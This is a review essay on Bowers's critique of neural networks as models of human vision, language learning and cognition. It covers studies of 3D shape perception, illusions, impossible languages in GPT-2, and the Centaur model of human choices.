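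There has been more progress on this test than on any of the others. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) cites Bowers's 2023 article as evidence of an earlier gap between networks and people, and reports that a network has closed it. People and networks had to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and a transformer called VGGT scored 83.0%, which was not a significant difference. DINOv2, which is VGGT's first stage, scored only 28.5%.

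VGGT was not trained on this task. It had learned to predict depth and camera position from several photographs of each scene. People were right on 92.5% of the trials on which VGGT was most confident, but on only 63.0% of those on which it was least confident. The task is different from Erdogan and Jacobs's, so the percentages are not comparable, but the results are strong evidence against any general claim that networks can't perceive three-dimensional shape. They also fit Bowers's view of what vision is for, since VGGT adds a stage to DINOv2 that is trained on a task close to working out what is in the world.

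Bowers and colleagues list many other failures. For example, they report that networks misjudge images designed to fool them, recognise distorted objects poorly, and struggle to combine familiar features in new ways. They also report that networks can memorise random noise, need to classify objects before detecting them, do not process outlines and surfaces separately, and do not benefit from extra surrounding shapes that make a target easier for people to see.

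### Where networks behave like people

Some controlled experiments have found similarities between deep networks and human vision. People misjudge how glossy a surface is because its shape and the lighting also affect how it looks. Storrs and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks made the same pattern of errors when they learned only to summarise and predict images, without being told the gloss, but not when they were trained to give the true gloss. Bowers accepts this result as a success, and it is impressive because the researchers compared two ways of learning and found that one led networks to match people even where people are wrong.

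Bowers also accepts that networks are sensitive to nonaccidental properties, which are features of an object that survive most changes of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. People notice changes in these properties more than changes of degree, such as a curve becoming slightly more curved. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found the same sensitivity in networks trained on ImageNet. In *Going after the bigger picture* (2023), Op de Beeck and Bracci objected that Bowers classed this study as prediction-based, although it tested a specific hypothesis and varied shape and category independently. Bowers and colleagues replied that the finding had surprised them and that they had since replicated it.

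Face inversion is more contested. People find faces much harder to recognise upside down, and the effect is larger than for other objects. The commentators Yovel and Abudarham say that networks show the same difference. Bowers and colleagues answer that the difference disappears in networks trained equally on faces and another category, such as birds. Most studies find that people who are experts on another category still have more trouble with inverted faces. Yovel and colleagues suggest that this is because birdwatchers are more expert at faces than at birds. Bowers and colleagues say that future work may support this, but that for now the networks do not match most of the human data.

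Bowers sometimes applies stricter standards to similarities between networks and people than to differences. Jacob and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks follow Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change is a fixed proportion of the original. Bowers objected that the effect appeared only for line length, not brightness, and only in late layers, whereas in people it arises early. These are reasonable points about mechanism, but he accepted networks' failures on same-different tasks without any human data.

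### MindSet and the noise ceiling

Bowers's group built a free toolbox of images and code, based on 30 psychological findings, to make controlled tests easier to run. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), which describes the toolbox, cites a 2024 conference poster in which Malhotra and Bowers reported that the Brain-Score benchmark's predictions for two visual areas, V4 and inferotemporal cortex, depended more on scene backgrounds than on the objects. If the result holds up, scene backgrounds are a confound in the benchmark.

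The toolbox offers three ways of testing a network:

- **Classification of unfamiliar kinds of picture.** The researcher trains a network on photographs and asks it to name, for instance, dotted line drawings of the same categories.
- **Similarity.** The researcher measures how alike the network's activity is for two pictures, which also works for objects the network has no name for.
- **Decoding.** The researcher freezes the network and trains a small additional network to read out one property, such as the size of a circle. An illusion should then distort the reading as it distorts human judgement.

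Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, including the two at the top of Brain-Score at the time.

| Experiment | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden shapes | Perceive the whole shape | Similar to people |
| Nonaccidental properties | Notice changes in them more than changes of degree | Similar to people |
| Relations between parts | Notice a changed relation more than a changed position | No such sensitivity |
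| Müller-Lyer illusion | See a line as longer with outward fins than with inward ones | Mostly absent |
| Ebbinghaus illusion | See a circle as larger among small circles than among large ones | Mixed |
| Jastrow illusion | See the lower of two identical arcs as longer | Mostly present, but some estimates were ten times the true size |
| Three sets of altered drawings | Name over 90% | Well below people |

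For the similarity and decoding tests, these results come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, which favors the networks. Some of the similarities broke down on closer analysis. The group says it did not intend a strong test and has "no doubt" that researchers can build networks that pass many of the experiments. The toolbox does not include human data for each experiment. Biscione and colleagues argue that the effects are robust enough that the toolbox does not need this data, and that giving researchers a dataset to match would encourage them to compete for a score.

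DiCarlo and colleagues are more optimistic about one of the failures Bowers cites. In 2022, Baker and Elder cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half left to right, and rejoined the halves, which kept most of the local shape but disrupted the overall shape. People became much worse at recognising the objects, while three well-known convolutional networks and a transformer did not show the human pattern. DiCarlo's group turned the study into a Brain-Score benchmark and found that some networks were within the noise ceiling, meaning they fitted the human data about as well as the variation between people allows.

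Bowers and colleagues welcomed the new benchmark but noted that the report from DiCarlo's group differed greatly from Baker and Elder's conclusion. As with earlier benchmarks, they wanted Brain-Score to measure the effect of the manipulation, in this case flipping the lower half, and not just overall accuracy of prediction. Both findings could be right, since DiCarlo's group had a much larger collection of networks. But the group's commentary did not name the successful networks or give their results for each condition, so it was weak evidence that these networks had overcome the failure. Doshi and colleagues also criticise the original test, because flipping half of a symmetrical shape leaves it unchanged and silhouettes can hide subtle differences. Their own results with rearranged patches are better evidence that some networks now use overall shape.

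### Models that cannot process photographs

Many of Bowers's critics say that failures like these matter little unless he can offer a better model. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that a science of vision needs image-computable models, meaning models that can take photographs as input. They object that models built around special laboratory pictures apply to a "near-zero fraction" of possible images.

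Bowers replies that recognising photographs is a bonus, and that a model should first explain experimental results. One of the alternatives he names is JIM, a neural network that implements Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory. Biederman and John Hummel, a co-author of Bowers's article, published JIM in 1992. It recognises simple line drawings and accounts for people's sensitivity to relations, which current networks fail to reproduce, but it cannot recognise anything in a photograph.

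Stephen Grossberg's models cover more of vision. In one classic demonstration, people look at a green disc inside a red ring. If the experimenter keeps the border between them still on the retina, the border fades and the whole figure looks red. In Grossberg's account, one circuit finds boundaries while another spreads colour across surfaces until a boundary stops it, so removing the boundary lets the red spread into the disc. Related models explain illusory outlines and how people see partly hidden objects, and one captures some of the cases in which adding shapes makes a target easier to see. Others learn new categories quickly without forgetting old ones, but Grossberg's models, too, cannot classify photographs.

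The charge that Bowers offers no alternatives is therefore wrong, but his answer is only partly convincing. Op de Beeck and Bracci value such models for understanding particular phenomena, but worry that psychology would be left with a collection of "niche solutions". No single model on Bowers's list explains all the effects he wants explained. By his own standard of severe testing, JIM's sensitivity to relations between parts is also weak evidence that human vision works as JIM does, because its designers built those relations in and the result was never in much doubt. These models explain certain findings better than networks do, which undermines an unqualified claim that networks are the best models of vision, but they do not amount to a better general model.

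### The four research routes

Among the commentators who misread Bowers as rejecting networks altogether, Yovel and Abudarham wrote that he wants psychologists to "abandon" them as models of human vision, and Love and Mok that he wants to replace them with "toy models". The four routes that his original article recommends are:

1. Adapt standard networks to fit psychological findings.
2. Build networks directly around psychological findings, as Grossberg and the designers of JIM did.
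3. Work on abilities that current networks lack, such as visual reasoning and generalising to new kinds of picture, perhaps by adding machinery for handling symbols.
4. Use simulated evolution to produce new designs, and test whether any of them turn out to be human-like.

The misreading is understandable because the article introduces the second route as a decision to "abandon" networks built for engineering purposes and offers only lukewarm support for the first, which it calls worth exploring "if only to highlight how very different approaches are needed".

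Bowers's own group has tested whether biological constraints make networks learn more like people. Standard networks can learn to sort a million pictures of random noise into arbitrary categories, which no person could do. Tsvetkov, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers added noise to the units' activity, limited how active a unit could become, and put a narrow bottleneck after the input, like the one in the optic nerve. The altered networks, like people, were much better at learning photographs than pictures of noise, but they were no better than standard networks at recognising degraded photographs.

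## Evidence from language models

Bowers makes a related argument about language, where the dispute is over what must be innate for children to learn their first one. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children have an innate "Universal Grammar", an inductive bias that rules out most conceivable grammars and lets them learn quickly. Language models start training with no knowledge of grammar and end up writing fluent text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, many people think this is highly relevant to what has to be innate. The boldest interpretation is that the models' success proves a learner can pick up grammar from examples alone, without any bias specific to language.

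### Differences between children and models

Bowers (2025), in *The successes and failures of artificial neural networks*, argues that the successes of small networks don't justify conclusions about what is innate, because networks and children learn in such different conditions and with such different resources. He accepts that these networks have had some success. One learned to match words with objects from video that a single child recorded with a head-mounted camera, and others learned syntax from about as much language as a child hears in a few years.

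In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) estimated that the best language models trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child gets. The gap has grown since. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport compare 30 trillion words for a large model with about 100 million for a person, a factor of 300,000.

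Models trained on human-sized amounts of text offer a fairer comparison, and researchers have built many of them for the BabyLM challenge. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, conclude that such models learn robust grammatical generalisations, though not yet through "cognitively plausible mechanisms". Wilcox and Newport add that the models still fall short of people. A model evidently doesn't need trillions of words to learn a good deal of grammar, which weakens the argument from quantity but doesn't refute it.

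Bowers also points out that children can turn degraded input into a well-structured language, while networks don't. In 2004, for instance, Singleton and Newport described a child who learned American Sign Language from inconsistent signing and surpassed the people he learned from. Wilcox and Newport agree that language models often lack this tendency, but they say that adult learners lack it too. The tendency may therefore come from another trait of children, such as limited memory, rather than from innate knowledge of grammar.

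People also find it much harder to master a language after a critical period. Networks have no such period, and Bowers reports that adding an "innate" bias to a network brings it closer to people in this respect. But a critical period doesn't restrict which grammars someone can learn, so a network might need a built-in decline in its ability to learn without needing any built-in grammar.

### Impossible languages

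Most of the experiments concern impossible languages, whose rules are found in no human language and which linguists think children could not learn in the normal way. If a network learns them as easily as real languages, it presumably lacks whatever bias makes them impossible for people.

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier words, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They also trained fresh copies on three altered versions of the same text. To make each version, they put a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed. They tested whether the networks preferred the correct verb form, singular or plural.

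| Version | What follows the marker | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| English | No change | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The remaining words in reverse order | 79.3% |
| Repeated | One random word 23 times, then the rest of the sentence | 73.2% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | A different word for each remaining word, from a fixed random list | 75.6% |

Under the reversal rule, for example, "The woman whose cat sleeps drinks tea" could become "The woman whose cat [marker] tea drinks sleeps". The network would then have to choose "sleeps" over "sleep" to agree with "cat", even though two words from the main clause now come between them. It chose the correct form as often in reversed sentences as in ordinary English.

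None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. But Mitchell and Bowers had only a few training runs per version, and the standard error for the repeated version was 4.6 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real drop of six points. They also measured accuracy only after training, so their results don't show whether the network learned the unnatural versions as quickly.

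Mitchell and Bowers then examined which connections the network used. They calculated how much a small adjustment that helped with one prediction would also affect another. On a scale where 1 is identical, the similarity was about 0.7 for the same verb in a normal and a reversed sentence, and close to zero for two different normal sentences. They conclude that the network has no general concept of agreement and does not separate natural rules from unnatural ones. The comparison is uneven, as they partly acknowledge, because the first kind of pair shares a verb and the second does not.

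### The dispute over what models find hard

In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors cited this experiment in *The New York Times* when they wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim more broadly. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on a dozen altered versions of it, and measured throughout training how well each model predicted new sentences in its own language. Their measure starts from the surprisal of each word:

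surprisal = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

English, or the version closest to it, always had the lowest perplexity, but the gaps varied a lot. Randomly shuffled sentences were the hardest. Next came versions with a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so that all five-word sentences, for example, were scrambled in the same way. Versions that scrambled words only within short stretches were easier, and the shorter the stretch, the closer they came to English. Reversed sentences were closer to their English control than most of the shuffled ones were. In two other versions, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words or word fragments after the verb. These differences were "quite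 minimal", in the paper's words, although a more targeted test confirmed that GPT-2 predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb.

Futrell and Mahowald cited this study, among others, as evidence that language models have inductive biases "that align with human language". Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that only two of the impossible languages were harder than English. One was random, so it had no word order to learn, and the other amounted to many random languages at once. They also argued that we should expect models to fail on some languages, because no learner can be good at everything, but that learning even some impossible languages falsifies the claim that models learn as people do.

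The learning curves support part of this reply. Bowers and Mitchell are right about the random shuffles, and GPT-2 did learn the reversed and counting versions almost as easily as English. But Bowers and Mitchell undercount the harder languages, since every altered version was harder to learn than English, as Futrell and Mahowald point out in their response. The versions scrambled within short stretches are the most informative, because a single fixed rule covers the whole text and GPT-2 still learned them less easily than English.

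In principle, these versions are as predictable as English. A fixed, reversible reordering turns each English sentence into exactly one scrambled sentence with the same probability, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both. GPT-2's worse scores must therefore come from its own biases. Kallini and colleagues suggest that it favours information locality, a property of human languages in which words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. But a learner with only this preference could still accept counting rules and reversed sentences, as GPT-2 more or less did, so this bias is much weaker than the one Chomsky has in mind.

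Later studies disagree about how general the result is. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found that real languages were easier for models than their scrambled versions in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Italian, which was about as easy with each pair of neighbouring words or word fragments swapped. However, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were harder than English scrambled in groups of three. Text was also no harder for the models to predict when its noun phrases used word orders found in no known language than when they used common ones, although the models generalised less well from the unused orders.

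Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. It learned the real language more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. This is the best independent support for Bowers, though the count treats a tiny difference the same as a large one. Ziv and colleagues also divided the text into units differently from the other groups, which might explain some of the conflict between their results. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a lower prediction error for natural language (0.83) than for the reversed version (1.81), but with only one training run for each.

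It is therefore too strong to say that language models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility", or that they consistently learn impossible ones less well. These later studies all used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and Ziv and colleagues caution that the results might not extend to more advanced models.

Bowers's argument also depends on people failing where models succeed, and the human evidence for that is limited. In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught adults an invented language, and none mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. But in 2003, Musso and colleagues found that German speakers could learn unnatural rules added to Italian and Japanese. Futrell and Mahowald cite this finding against Bowers. Mitchell and Bowers had noted that the learners responded faster to natural rules, and that activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language,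 was associated with learning the natural rules but not the unnatural ones. Mitchell and Bowers suggest that adults learn unnatural rules using other mental abilities.

The obvious experiment, raising children on an impossible language, would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. They prefer to treat both the successes and failures of models as clues to which biases support language learning, and they credit Mitchell and Bowers with helping to start this work.

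### Building biases into a network

Futrell and Mahowald argue that the biases a learner needs can be soft preferences, many of them also useful for other tasks, rather than strict rules about grammar. They do not claim that nothing is innate, so their view is closer to Bowers's than the exchange over impossible languages suggests, though he thinks current models lack biases specific to language.

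McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a neural network prior expectations about how languages are structured. They used a Bayesian model with explicit expectations of this kind to generate many small artificial languages, trained a network on these until it could learn a new one from a few examples, and then trained it on real English. Bowers wrote a separate comment on this work. He and Mitchell say in their reply to Futrell and Mahowald that the method does not make language models "much more data efficient".

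A gain that small would also be a problem for Bowers. He can argue that McCoy and Griffiths chose the wrong biases, but a critic could conclude that missing biases are not the main reason networks need so much text. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, had already remarked that people who speak of "inductive biases" assume that a list of built-in priors could make up for the limits of what children hear.

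Treating language models as learners that started with no relevant biases is also a problem. Chemla and Nefdt argue in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) that engineers have kept the designs that learned language well and dropped the others, in a process resembling natural selection. If so, a model's success does not prove that a learner can do without biases suited to language. Nor can we infer from a model's failures that people have a Universal Grammar, since the model might have the wrong general biases.

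### Centaur

Centaur is a language model meant to predict how people behave in psychology experiments of almost any kind. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, and published it in *Nature* in July 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each record gave the instructions, what the person saw and what the person chose, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the choices.

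Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. They also tested it on three tasks outside the training data. One was a familiar task with a new cover story, another had three options where the training version had two, and the third involved logical reasoning, a domain the training data did not cover. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama on all three. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who did not work on the study, called it "pretty impressive" in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind* in *The New York Times*.

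Bowers called Centaur "absurd". In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues welcome the collection of experiments as a valuable resource, but they argue that nobody has severely tested the model, that it ignores basic limits of the human mind, and that it would explain little even if it respected them.

Bowers and his colleagues object to testing Centaur by its average score, which can hide failures on the most informative trials. Psychologists often design an experiment around a few critical trials on which rival theories disagree. Suppose that 5 trials in 100 are critical, and that one model gives a probability of 0.8 to the person's choice on the other 95 but only 0.2 on those five. Its average error, measured as −ln p, is 0.29. A model that gives 0.7 on every trial has an average error of 0.36, so the first model scores better even though it gets the critical trials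 wrong. Bowers and his colleagues need only show that Centaur's scores could not reveal this fault, not that Centaur has it. Binz and colleagues could answer the objection by reporting whether Centaur reproduces the main effect in each experiment.

### Tests of memory and reaction time

Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that no person could do. *Science* reported in July 2025 that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. It also gave responses in 1 millisecond when they asked it to, far faster than any person could react.

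Testing Centaur's memory seems fair even though it was trained to predict choices, because its training data included digit-span tasks, in which people try to repeat a list of numbers, and Binz and colleagues present it as a model of human cognition in general. This assumes that the instructions asked Centaur to respond as a participant would and not simply to copy the list. The result is easy to explain. Kallini and Potts note that many current language models have, in effect, perfect memory over long sequences of words. Fine-tuning on lists of ordinary length does not necessarily remove that ability, and no experiment with people would have used a list of 256 digits, so the training data would not have included examples of people failing at that length.

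The reaction-time test is less convincing. Centaur generates text, so a response time of 1 millisecond is part of its output, not a measurement of how long it took. The result shows that Centaur will follow an instruction that no human participant could follow. That matters to anyone who wants to use it in place of participants, but it is weak evidence about how well Centaur predicts behaviour under normal instructions.

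The two tests don't overturn Centaur's success on held-out people and tasks, but they suggest that the model reproduces human behaviour over the range experiments usually cover without having the limits that produce this behaviour in people. Federico Adolfi, who has worked with Bowers, made a similar point about range to *Science*, calling 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition".

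### Whether Centaur can help to explain anything

In their preprint, Binz and colleagues call for future research to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition", so they do not present Centaur as a finished theory. They also compare their results with an earlier proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models would compete across ten experiments, and say that Centaur won the equivalent of sixteen such decathlons.

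Binz and colleagues' best answer to the charge that prediction explains nothing is an example in their *Nature* paper, in which people chose between two products using several experts' ratings. The researchers first had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be using, and turned it into a simple formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not. Centaur could not have predicted these choices if they were just noise, so they point to something missing from the theory. The researchers revised the simple model to allow people to combine two rules of thumb instead of using one or the other, and it then predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

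This contributes to theory, and Bowers's objection seems too sweeping if it means that a purely predictive model cannot help. But the method would work with any sufficiently accurate predictor, whether or not it resembled a mind. The simple model provides the explanation, and Centaur shows where that explanation is incomplete. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour rather than cognition, and that the same approach could model data from any domain, including data that did not come from people.

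Another proposed use of Centaur is to try out experiments before recruiting participants. This is more demanding than predicting a person's next choice, because for prediction Centaur is given the choices that the person has already made. A simulated participant has to continue from its own earlier choices, so small differences from human behaviour can build up. Musslick and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks that included reversal learning, in which the better option changes partway through, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. They found that Centaur predicted people's choices well, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs.
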